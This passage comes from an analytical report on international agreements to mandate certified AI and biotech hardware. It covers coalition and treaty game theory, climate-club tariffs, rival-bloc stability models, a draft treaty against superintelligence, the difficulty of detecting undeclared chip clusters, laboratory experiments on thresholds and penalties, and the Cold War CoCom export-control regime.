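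The objection still holds when states deal with one another year after year. The FAO study shows that the threat never to cooperate again after a violation could sustain full cooperation among any number of countries, provided they valued the next period at least half as much as the present one. But Barrett argues that states would renegotiate, because after a violation they would all do better to resume cooperating than to continue the punishment. If they do renegotiate, full cooperation among three or more states may be impossible to sustain.

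The same article argues that a treaty able to deter states from staying out can also deter members from cheating without further measures, because the worst violation a member can commit is to behave like an outsider. This assumes that other states can detect the violation. A refusal to join is public, but a member that secretly makes uncertified chips may escape punishment, so a hardware treaty would still need inspections.

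### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) estimated how large a penalty might be enough to get countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Members of the proposed club would all set a domestic price on carbon dioxide emissions at or above an agreed minimum, and would charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would apply even to goods whose production caused hardly any emissions, because its purpose is to make countries join.

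A small tariff can be credible because it may benefit the country that imposes it. Foreign sellers absorb part of the tariff by lowering their prices, so the importing country gains at their expense. Nordhaus illustrates the effect with the United States, assuming that all other high-income countries have joined and the carbon price is $25 a tonne. Compared with staying out, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off with no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off with a 4 per cent tariff.

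His model divides the world into 15 regions. He tested four carbon prices, each with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent:

- With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price.
- At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2 per cent or more achieved full participation.
- At $50, tariffs of 5 per cent or more achieved over 90 per cent of the possible economic gain.
- At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region.

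A stricter rule may therefore achieve less than a moderate one. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target, because the higher target raised the cost of joining but not the cost of being shut out, and most regions preferred to pay the tariff. Designers of a hardware treaty would face the same choice. More states might accept a rule requiring a signed certificate than one requiring a full mathematical proof, and the weaker rule could provide more protection if the stronger one kept enough states from joining.

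Nordhaus's results contain no participation threshold like the one in the example, partly because he defines stability differently. He counts a coalition as stable only if no group of countries would gain by changing sides together. In the example, states move one at a time, so a coalition of four can remain stuck below the threshold of 50. But if the 96 outsiders all joined at once, each one's payoff would rise from 3.8 to 96.5, so the coalition of four is not stable under Nordhaus's definition. His simulations thus assume that countries can coordinate their entry. Nordhaus acknowledges that he has no clear answer to how a club would start.

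### Retaliation, unequal states and side payments

Outsiders may answer a tariff with tariffs of their own. Nordhaus assumes that they do not, because his proposal includes amendments to international trade law that would forbid retaliation, but powerful outsiders might ignore them. In the 100-state example, retaliation that cost each member 0.02 per outsider would raise the threshold from 50 to 64, just as the cost of imposing the penalty did. A modelling study summarised by the research library Altiorem found that retaliatory tariffs could reduce global welfare enough to cancel the environmental gains from a large coalition.

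Nordhaus himself warns that linking other goals to trade could damage an open trading system that took decades to build. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate and recommends separate but linked agreements for individual greenhouse gases. Governments could similarly negotiate separately on DNA synthesisers and AI chips, so that a dispute over chips would be less likely to delay an agreement on synthesisers.

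Real states also differ in what they would gain and lose by joining. In Nordhaus's simulations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 per cent of cases and the European Union in 83 per cent, but China in 63 per cent, India in 53 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent. Countries whose production causes high emissions had more to lose. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries with different demand for fuel and different exposure to environmental damage. Depending on how unequal the groups were, the threat of an embargo could bring everyone in, but it could also be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. For hardware, the hardest state to bring in may be one that sees uncertified AI as a military advantage. Its cost of joining could be far above 3.5, and a tariff of a few per cent would hardly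 affect its decision.

Members can pay reluctant states to join instead of penalizing them for staying out. In the example without a penalty, a fifth state loses 2.5 by joining, since its payoff falls from 4 to 1.5. Its certification gives the four existing members 1 each, so they could cover its loss by paying it 0.625 each and still be better off. But each of the four would then have 0.875 and could get 4 by leaving, if the others carried on. Because of this incentive to leave, payments can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, only with some form of commitment, as Carraro and Siniscalco found.

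Nordhaus has another reason for excluding payments from his club, which is that members could keep changing how the gains are divided. Suppose three regions gain 300 from cooperating and divide it equally, and that a majority can change the division. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but a new majority can then change that division too. Payments could also be expensive. *Side payments*, a study that simulates the growth of climate clubs, puts them at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Barrett still sees a role for payments alongside sanctions, because a poor country may stay out if it lacks money or has little interest in the benefit. Penalising such a country would be unfair unless richer members helped with its costs. In a hardware regime, this would apply to countries with weak enforcement that would join if somebody paid for inspectors and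 laboratories.

### Why shares of production may matter more than the number of states

The threshold of 50 states depends on all 100 being equally important in trade. For hardware they would not be, and a better measure might be the members' combined share of production. Let the penalty on an outsider be 5 × S, where S is the members' share of world supply. With 100 equal states, this is the same as the earlier penalty of 0.05 per member. If the other costs and benefits stay the same, an outsider gains by joining when 5S is greater than 2.5, that is, when members control more than half of the supply. Now suppose that five states produce 12 per cent each and the other 95 share the remaining 40 per cent. The five large producers would pass the threshold by themselves, with 60 per cent of supply, while the other 95 together would fall short of it.

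Buyers can have the same kind of influence if they refuse uncertified imports. The study summarised by Altiorem found that climate coalitions were unlikely to remain stable without the United States and Europe, whose large import volumes gave the trade sanctions much of their force. A minimum-participation clause for hardware could therefore require members to account for a certain share of production or purchases, instead of requiring a certain number of ratifications.

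Concentrated production may also make some states' participation less important. If every factory able to make advanced AI chips were in a participating state, and the producers applied the rule to exports as well as domestic sales, new chips would contain a checker wherever they were sold. A country without such factories could refuse to join and still have no legal source of new uncertified chips. Each producer would be tempted to sell unrestricted chips to customers willing to pay more, but a handful of producers could watch each other closely, and one defection would matter enough to provoke a serious response. However, a country that cannot buy unrestricted chips has a stronger reason to build its own factories, and the penalty for staying out becomes weaker as it succeeds.

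A large share of production helps least against hazards that need only one uncertified machine. Suppose each state receives a benefit of 100 if all 100 certify their DNA synthesisers, and nothing otherwise. When the other 99 have certified, the last state gets a net 96.5 by joining and 0 by staying out, so full participation is stable without any penalty. But this assumes the last state wants the protection as much as the others do. If it does not, it can deny the others the benefit by staying out, even if it makes hardly any of the world's synthesisers.

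## How proposed AI agreements deal with states that stay outside

Whether a hardware agreement lasts depends on both its members and the states outside it. Aarne and Petrie analyse the members' side with a model of only two players. Other proposals include explicit rules for outsiders, ranging from trade restrictions to military attack.

### A model of two rival blocs

Aarne and Petrie suppose that two large states or blocs have agreed to limit AI development and to check on each other through flexHEGs. Either can secretly break the agreement to get ahead. Once the other finds out, it abandons the limits too, and both race to build the most capable AI. The model has four terms:

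- **U(C)** is the value of continued cooperation to each side, set at 1.
- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive technological lead without a catastrophe. If U(W) is 2, a state values winning twice as much as cooperation.
- **P(doom)** is the probability that an unrestrained race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a destructive war or the loss of human control over AI.
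- **P(W|D)** is the probability that the side that breaks the agreement first wins the race, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. The agreement is stable if neither side expects to gain by breaking it first:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, the value of winning the race, U(W), is 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe, P(doom), is 0.1. The agreement then holds if 1.35 × P(W|D) < 1, which means a government's chance of winning after breaking the agreement, P(W|D), must be below 0.74. A government would break it only if it thought its odds of winning were about 3 to 1 or better, and Aarne and Petrie think fast detection would make such odds very unlikely. They base P(doom) partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome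 as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10 per cent because their model concerns a race without coordination and includes lesser catastrophes.

The table shows how the limit on P(W|D) changes with the other two terms.

| | P(doom) = 0.05 | P(doom) = 0.1 | P(doom) = 0.3 | P(doom) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(W) = 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 | always stable |
| U(W) = 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
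| U(W) = 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| U(W) = 5 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Between equal rivals, the side that moves first should have at least an even chance of winning, so a limit below 0.5 means the agreement fails even if moving first brings no advantage. When P(doom) is 0.1, the limit falls below 0.5 once U(W) exceeds about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie put U(W) near 1 for a state that mainly wants to keep its present position, and between 2 and 10 for one that values territory and resources in proportion to their amount. They chose 1.5 as a compromise. An agreement with the second kind of state would be fragile unless its government thought a catastrophe quite likely.

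They also give a simpler rule: cooperation is stable for any value of P(W|D) if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W). This does not follow from their own condition, which gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W). The two thresholds are equal when U(W) is 2, but when U(W) is 4, the simpler rule implies that a P(doom) of 0.3 is high enough. A state with an even chance of winning would then expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4 from breaking the agreement, more than the 1 it gets from keeping it.

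Aarne and Petrie's example treats losing the race as no better than catastrophe, which makes the agreement look more stable than it would be. They accept that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing the race were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit in their example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61.

The same calculation applies to the decision to join, except that one side may already be ahead. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning. With the example's other values, it expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing and 1 from cooperating, so it stays out. It would join if it thought P(doom) was above about 0.17, or if the other side offered concessions that raised the value of cooperation above 1.08.

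### Checking compliance or enforcing rules on the chip

In a verification-based agreement, members use flexHEGs only to supply evidence of compliance. If one member cheats or stops supplying evidence, the others can drop their own restrictions at once, which keeps P(W|D) close to 0.5. But all members still have many chips that they could immediately use for forbidden work, so a breakdown could start a very fast race.

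In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden computations. They accept new rules only if all or most members have signed them cryptographically, so no government can quickly cancel the rules on its own. But a state might secretly find a flaw that lets it unlock its own chips in large numbers. Its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and it could refuse to sign the update that would unlock them. The probability that a state wins if it defects, P(W|D), could then be much higher than 0.5.

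Aarne and Petrie expect a verification-based agreement to be more stable, provided it would control the dangers while it lasted. They make an exception for a world in which breaking the rules for a few hours could bring decisive victory, a scenario they did not find plausible in 2025.

A state that makes its own chips could still gradually leave an enforced ruleset, although other members would have time to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest that members might spread the supply chain across countries so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. When they wrote, no country had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced AI chips.

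The choice between the two designs also affects a country that buys flexHEG chips but never joins. If the chips only verify compliance, the country can ignore requests for evidence unless the members have some way to punish it. If the chips enforce a ruleset, the country has to follow rules it never accepted, at least until it breaks into the enclosure.

### A third state that never joins

The two-player model assumes that the major risks disappear if both sides cooperate, which is true only if nobody else can cause them. The model can count a smaller country as part of a bloc if that country follows the bloc's leader, but it assigns no payoff to an independent outsider. It therefore cannot show whether such a state would gain by joining, or how many states must join before the rest follow. Coalition theory studies these questions.

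A small extension, again with invented numbers, shows how an outsider could also undermine cooperation between the two blocs. Let q be the probability that the outsider overtakes both of them or causes a catastrophe while they hold back. Assume that either outcome is worth 0 to them, and that the outsider would have no chance if they raced. Cooperation is now worth 1 − q instead of 1, so the condition becomes:

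U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1 − q

With Aarne and Petrie's example values and a P(W|D) of 0.6, the left side is 0.81, so the agreement holds if q is below 0.19. If q is above 0.19, each bloc does better by racing, even though neither has cheated and detection works perfectly.

The risk from outsiders probably grows with time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

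In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO sign a limit on the computing power used to train AI, while some less capable states stay out. In the situation he thinks would typically lead a signatory to withdraw, an outsider that was far behind has obtained enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Finke recommends that signatories give four months' notice before they leave, because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months. A signatory that noticed the project at the start could be free of its obligations by the time the outsider was ready. If it noticed two months late, it would still be bound for two months after the outsider was ready.

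Four months is fairly short for a treaty and would fall at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites. He adds that the figure is based on the assumptions that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power, and that construction does not become faster. An outsider could thus bring down the agreement by giving a member a good reason to withdraw, even if the outsider had not built anything dangerous.

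### What outsiders would lose

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, have written a full draft treaty with detailed rules for non-members. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also place every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility open to inspectors. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would do much of the checking at first, because Scher and colleagues expect sufficiently secure on-chip mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop.

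Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. Sales of other advanced chips would need authorisation and tracking, and the draft defines "advanced" broadly enough to include many chips unrelated to AI. Members could trade AI chips among themselves, but both the United States and China would have to approve any sale of chip-making machines, even to another member, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

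An outsider could still use the internet to rent chips in a member country. Inspectors there would monitor how the chips were used, but the outsider would gain some of the benefits of membership. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals only as a possible further step. A ban would make staying out less attractive but, like any embargo, would encourage the outsider to make its own chips.

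The main incentive to join is permission to own and make AI chips under supervision. Members might also offer security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose economic sanctions on states that still refused. If credible evidence showed that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, the draft would allow members to sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. Such action would be a last resort, normally after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

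Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of their main models, did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, or North Korea, which withdrew, from acquiring nuclear weapons. They argue that even one exception would be intolerable with superintelligence, so they add the threat of force. But that threat would be least believable against an outsider with nuclear weapons, which could retaliate. The threat would also be out of proportion to most hazards that certified hardware is meant to control, such as an unsafe factory robot.

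Taiwan needs a separate arrangement because its disputed status makes ordinary membership difficult and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for AI. A territory could then take part in the regime in practice without joining the treaty, if it applied the rules and admitted inspectors.

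*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), an earlier proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, is based on a similar test. It proposes jurisdictional certification, in which an international organisation would certify that states, rather than companies or individual AI systems, meet minimum standards of oversight. Participating states would refuse to import goods from uncertified states if the supply chain involved AI. They could also stop exporting specialised AI hardware to those states. A state might have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate, which would discourage members from trading with outsiders.

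Certifying states makes border checks easier. A customs officer cannot tell from a car whether its maker used an unsafe AI system to design it, but can easily check whether its country of origin has a certificate. However, this approach penalizes careful companies in uncertified states along with careless ones. A government that wants to comply but lacks inspectors could also fail to get certified.

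| | Jurisdictional certification | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is excluded | States without a certificate | States that have not joined, unless they accept equivalent inspections |
| What they lose | Markets for goods made with AI, and possibly AI hardware | AI chips, chip-making machines and free access to other advanced chips |
| What they can still get | Goods and markets that do not involve AI | Monitored chips rented from members |
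| Why they might join | To regain export markets | To own and make AI chips, and to avoid sanctions or attack |

The two schemes would put pressure on different countries. A country that exports many manufactured goods would suffer most from losing its certificate, while a country that wants large data centres but has no chip industry would suffer most from a hardware embargo. Neither scheme would have much influence over a state that exports little to the members and can make its own chips. Neither is close to adoption. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still write, in the version of their treaty published in conference proceedings in July 2026, that the political will for it does not exist.

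### Finding the chips that an agreement misses

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine whether agreements of this kind would be technically enforceable. They divide the task into three sub-problems:

- **Preventing escape from the control regime:** inspectors must stop members from using known, monitored chips for forbidden work.
- **Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition:** all relevant new chips must go from the factory to a monitored facility.
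- **Detecting hidden capacity:** inspectors must find existing chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten use this scheme to compare eight proposals, including the Scher draft. Of the 34 kinds of measure they list, 15 are for controlling chips that inspectors already know about, 11 for tracking or restricting new chips, and 8 for finding hidden ones. Seven proposals provide for on-site inspectors, but only three restrict exports of AI chips and only two restrict exports of chip-making equipment. Only the Scher draft is listed as restricting cloud access for non-members, and it leaves the ban optional. Few proposals include these restrictions partly because four of the eight concentrate on verification methods and do not set out a complete agreement.

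Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by its large cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with no distinctive features on the outside. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis, in which a computer program found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

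Ownership records give some idea of how many chips could be hidden. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch had matched only 15 per cent of all the chips to specific buildings, although it had looked only for large sites.

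Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, the level their draft treaty bans. At the same efficiency, 1,000 would take about 12 days and the 100 in a container about four months. A secret project could therefore break the treaty from a building that satellites would probably overlook. The resulting model would not necessarily be dangerous, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger. However, they cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 H100s today, it would need fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years. They want to restrict AI research partly to slow this trend.

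All three sub-problems are harder in a state that never joined, because inspectors have no right to enter. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any chip factory that inspectors cannot track, but an outsider has no obligation to close its own. It also does not declare its existing chips, whereas members' declarations would bring most of their chips under control. Inspectors in a member state can study electricity records and fly over suspicious sites, but to monitor an uncooperative outsider they would have to rely mainly on satellites, spies and informants. Even if they found a hidden data centre, the members would still have to persuade or force the outsider's government to let them in.

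## Laboratory experiments on thresholds, holdouts and penalties

Treaty designers assume that governments will respond to penalties and entry rules roughly as game theory predicts. Nobody can run a controlled trial on governments, but economists have tested some of these predictions by paying students to play simplified versions of the games.

### Avoiding a disaster together

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold needed to prevent a disaster, each player lost €15. The chips stood for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, but the instructions did not mention the climate, so the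 chips could equally stand for certified machines.

Before buying, each player made a non-binding proposal for the group's target and a non-binding pledge of how many chips they would buy. All ten players then bought chips once, at the same time. With a threshold of 150, each player ended with €12.50 if everyone bought 15 chips and with −€4 if nobody bought any. A separate payment of €20 ensured that no student lost money overall.

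Ten groups played each of four versions:

- **Threshold of 150, loss of €15:** eight groups avoided the disaster.
- **Threshold of 150, loss anywhere from €10 to €20:** all ten avoided it.
- **Threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, loss of €15:** nine groups bought too few chips to have any chance of escape, and one reduced the probability of disaster to 93 per cent.
- **Both uncertain:** seven groups had no chance, and three reduced the probability to between 80 and 91 per cent.

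A spinning wheel determined the uncertain values. Disaster occurred in all 20 groups with an uncertain threshold and in only two groups with a known one, each time because one player in the known-threshold group bought far fewer chips than pledged.

The difference comes from what one more chip is worth to its buyer. Suppose the threshold is exactly 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each. The tenth player can buy the last 15 for €6, get €0.75 of that back and avoid a loss of €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the probability of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, so with the usual €0.05 return the buyer gets €0.20 from a chip that costs €1. The ten players together get €2, so the purchase would benefit the group but not the buyer, and the uncertainty has therefore turned a coordination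 game back into a prisoners' dilemma.

The same reasoning shows how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, an extra chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which is at least €1 only if R is about 15.8 or less. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this limit by adding three narrower ranges, with ten groups of ten for each. They reused the 2012 experiment's results for the fixed threshold and the widest range.

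| Possible thresholds | Chips needed to be safe | Average bought by a group | Groups that removed all risk | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 117.4 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 165 | 112.9 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 200 | 77.2 | none | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, as the theory predicted. An extra chip is worth €1.55 to its buyer when the range is 145 to 155, but €0.80 when it is 140 to 160. The six groups in the second row that did not remove all the risk could still succeed, whereas every group in the third row was certain to fail. Fewer groups removed all the risk in the second row than in the first, possibly because ten players cannot split 155 chips equally.

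The theory was less accurate about how much people would give. It predicted that players beyond the dividing line would buy nothing, but many bought their ten cheap chips. Groups also seem to cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. But this partial effort rarely reduced the risk of disaster. Players facing the widest range proposed a higher average group target than those with a fixed threshold, 166 chips instead of 152, but bought about half as many.

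### Voting to change the rules

States negotiate their own rules, but students in the threshold games had to follow those set by the experimenters. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, therefore let groups of five choose between two games. Each group played 20 rounds and chose the game by simple majority vote before every block of five rounds. Each token was worth €0.10.

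The first game was a prisoners' dilemma. Each player began a round with 5 tokens and could give them up so that every player, including the giver, received 2. Everyone got 10 if all contributed and 5 if nobody did, but each player was 3 tokens better off by not contributing. In the second game, only contributors received the benefit, so contributing left a player better off once enough others contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg call this a tipping game, and it resembles a treaty that benefits only its members.

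In one version, the tipping game also gave each player 10 tokens if everyone contributed. Eleven of the 20 groups chose it at the first vote, and the other nine chose it at the second. In another version, contributing in the tipping game cost 2 tokens more, so each player got only 8 if everyone contributed. No group chose this game at the first vote, nine were playing it after the last vote, and ten never tried it.

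Most groups that avoided the more expensive tipping game probably made a mistake. In the prisoners' dilemma, contributions fell from 62 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the last, while groups that switched were all contributing by the end of each block. Groups that cooperated fairly well in the prisoners' dilemma were the least likely to switch. Three-quarters of the players who voted against switching both before and after their group switched earned more in the tipping game. This suggests that the groups that stayed were not just made up of less cooperative people who would have failed in either game.

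A hardware agreement could meet the same resistance. Checking compliance costs more than relying on promises to behave carefully, so a treaty based on promises looks better if everyone keeps them. Governments might prefer such a treaty for years, even as compliance declined.

Players are also slow to accept fines. Barrett and Dannenberg describe two experiments by Dal Bó and colleagues in which people could vote to fine uncooperative play in a two-player prisoners' dilemma. In each, only about half voted for the fine, although groups that adopted it earned more. But when players could vote again before each of five rounds, 18 of 20 groups had the fine at the end.

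### Linking trade to contributions

Barrett and Dannenberg tested a trade penalty in their 2019 study of coercive trade agreements. Each of the four main versions of the experiment had 20 groups of five students, who played 25 rounds for tokens worth €0.04 each. In the first five rounds, players traded freely whether or not they contributed to the shared benefit. Before each later block of five rounds, the group voted on whether to link trade to contributions. If it chose the link, contributors and non-contributors imposed tariffs on each other.

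The versions differed in how much players gained from trade. Under the link, a player earned more by contributing if at least three of the other four players also contributed when the gains were large, but only if all four contributed when the gains were small.

They also differed in how a group adopted the link. Under the one-vote rule, a single player could impose it on the group, but no one had to contribute. Under the agreement rule, the link needed three votes if trade gains were large or four if they were small, and those who voted for it had to contribute for the next five rounds.

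| Gains from trade and rule | Groups that linked at the first vote | Groups that linked at the last vote | Final contributions with the link | Final contributions without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, one vote | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 94% | 17% |
| Large, agreement | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 99% | 36% (one group) |
| Small, one vote | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 72% | 18% |
| Small, agreement | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 100% | 25% |

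The one-vote rule brought in the penalty sooner but made it less reliable. When trade gains were small, fewer than half the groups coordinated successfully under the link, and average earnings were not significantly higher with it than without it. In 15 of the 18 cases where a group failed under this rule, it either kept the link and failed again or abandoned the link.

The agreement rule works like a trade penalty combined with a minimum-participation clause, so in theory nobody can lose by supporting it. Yet half the groups with large trade gains and 12 of the 20 with small ones did not adopt it at the first vote. Players who never used the link expected others to behave about the same with or without it, so they may not have understood how much it would change people's choices.

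Contributions were almost complete once an agreement took effect, partly because the rules prevented its supporters from backing out. Barrett and Dannenberg tested how much that commitment mattered with another version, in which a majority could adopt the link but nobody had to contribute. This version did no better than the one-vote rule. A conference resolution in favour of penalties might therefore achieve much less than a treaty that obliges its members to comply.

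### Minimum-participation rules and deliberate blocking

Other experiments let players decide how many members an agreement needs before it takes effect. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, argue that players who care only about their own payoffs will vote for the most efficient membership requirement, and that a coalition of that size will then form.

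McEvoy reports in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* that the prediction holds only in part. The rule was highly effective when efficiency required everybody to join. When efficiency required only some players to join, players often deliberately blocked coalitions that would have been profitable for their members, possibly because they objected to letting others benefit for free.

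In the example with 100 states, each outsider gains eight times as much as each of the four members of the stable coalition, so the members might object. Coalition theory assumes that they will accept their small gain because it is better than nothing, but a player who resents the outsiders' advantage may prefer that nobody gains.

Even that small coalition may not form if governments care about fairness or fear having to defend such a bargain to voters. A hardware treaty that openly excused some capable countries could face this objection, even if its members would benefit from it. A penalty on outsiders would reduce their advantage and might make the treaty easier to accept.

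### Differences between students and governments

The players were students who decided only for themselves. A government has to deal with a legislature, military commanders and companies that want to sell chips, and it may sign a treaty that its successor rejects. It also has expert advisers and years to negotiate, so it might see the advantage of an entry rule more readily than a student does. The experiments cannot show which of these differences matters more.

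Barrett and Dannenberg gave every player in a group the same resources and the same potential gains and losses. No player had the economic power of the United States or China, and none could make the computer chips that others needed. In the threshold game, eight players buying the maximum of 20 game chips each could have reached 150 without the other two, but they could not make up a shortfall because everyone bought at once. A large state that saw a smaller one holding out could increase its own contribution, offer the holdout money or threaten it.

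None of the players could cheat in secret, because the computer recorded every contribution and showed it to the group. Players who had committed to an agreement also could not break it. A state, however, might join a hardware treaty and then run an undeclared chip factory. Experiments of this kind therefore give better evidence about whether states would join a treaty than about whether they would comply with it.

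The penalties were also automatic. Once a group had adopted the trade link, non-contributors faced tariffs, and no player had to decide whether imposing them was worth the cost. The results support the idea that a reliable penalty can change behaviour, but they do not show whether governments would carry out an expensive threat.

### A mandate with an unknown danger point

A hardware mandate meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would resemble the harder threshold game. The danger point would be the amount of uncertified computing power somebody would need to cause the catastrophe. Nobody knows that amount, and it probably falls as AI methods improve. A government therefore cannot tell whether certifying one more data centre will prevent the catastrophe. Governments might announce ambitious targets and then certify too few data centres to meet them.

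A treaty can set a limit, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does for training runs. This gives inspectors a definite figure to check, but the actual danger point remains unknown. A government that thinks the danger starts at a much higher level could exceed the limit slightly without expecting a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg think climate negotiators wanted scientists to identify the threshold because one chosen by politicians would not be credible.

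The comparison may be too pessimistic if the possible loss is large enough. In the poker-chip game, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would make the extra €1 chip worth buying even with a range of 100 to 200, since 95/100 + 0.05 = 1. So governments that feared human extinction might tolerate far more uncertainty about the danger point than the students did. But Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses that large. Their players also knew the range and that every value in it was equally likely, whereas governments disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is possible at all.

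Where fear of crossing the threshold is not enough, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties that change incentives directly. They suggest trade restrictions and technical standards that become more valuable to each country as others adopt them. Their example is MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, which set a standard for oil tankers. Coastal states had an incentive to bar non-compliant tankers from their ports, so shipowners had a reason to meet the standard wherever they were based. A similar rule could work for drones, but not for foreign data centres that people use over a network.

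## CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg case: controlled technology in the Cold War

Unlike the students in these experiments, companies subject to Cold War export controls could cheat in secret, and some did so for years. The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and other communist states. It began work in Paris in January 1950 and closed in March 1994. CoCom tried to deny advanced machines to outsiders, whereas a hardware mandate would mainly try to ensure that machines contain a checker. But both rely on many governments to control goods that foreign buyers badly want, so CoCom's record is useful evidence about diversion, though it has little bearing on harms that reach a country through networks or infection.

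### A committee without a treaty

CoCom grew from seven members to 17, including Japan and nearly all of NATO. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement, since no treaty obliged members to take part or follow its decisions. CoCom kept its control lists secret, partly to protect member governments from political opposition at home. The three lists covered atomic energy, munitions, and "dual-use" industrial goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

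Restrictions required unanimous agreement. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country had to ask for an exception, which any other member could veto. The committee had 18 days to decide and could extend this by two weeks. Governments could approve sales of roughly half of the industrial goods, the less sensitive ones, without asking the committee.

The veto was limited because each government decided whether to bring a sale to the committee. In 1976 Cyril Bath, an American manufacturer, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because similar presses were available from France. French companies had exported such presses without asking CoCom, but France never admitted this, so the committee saw no grounds for an exception and rejected the American sale. France kept the business, although any harm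 to Western security would affect every member.

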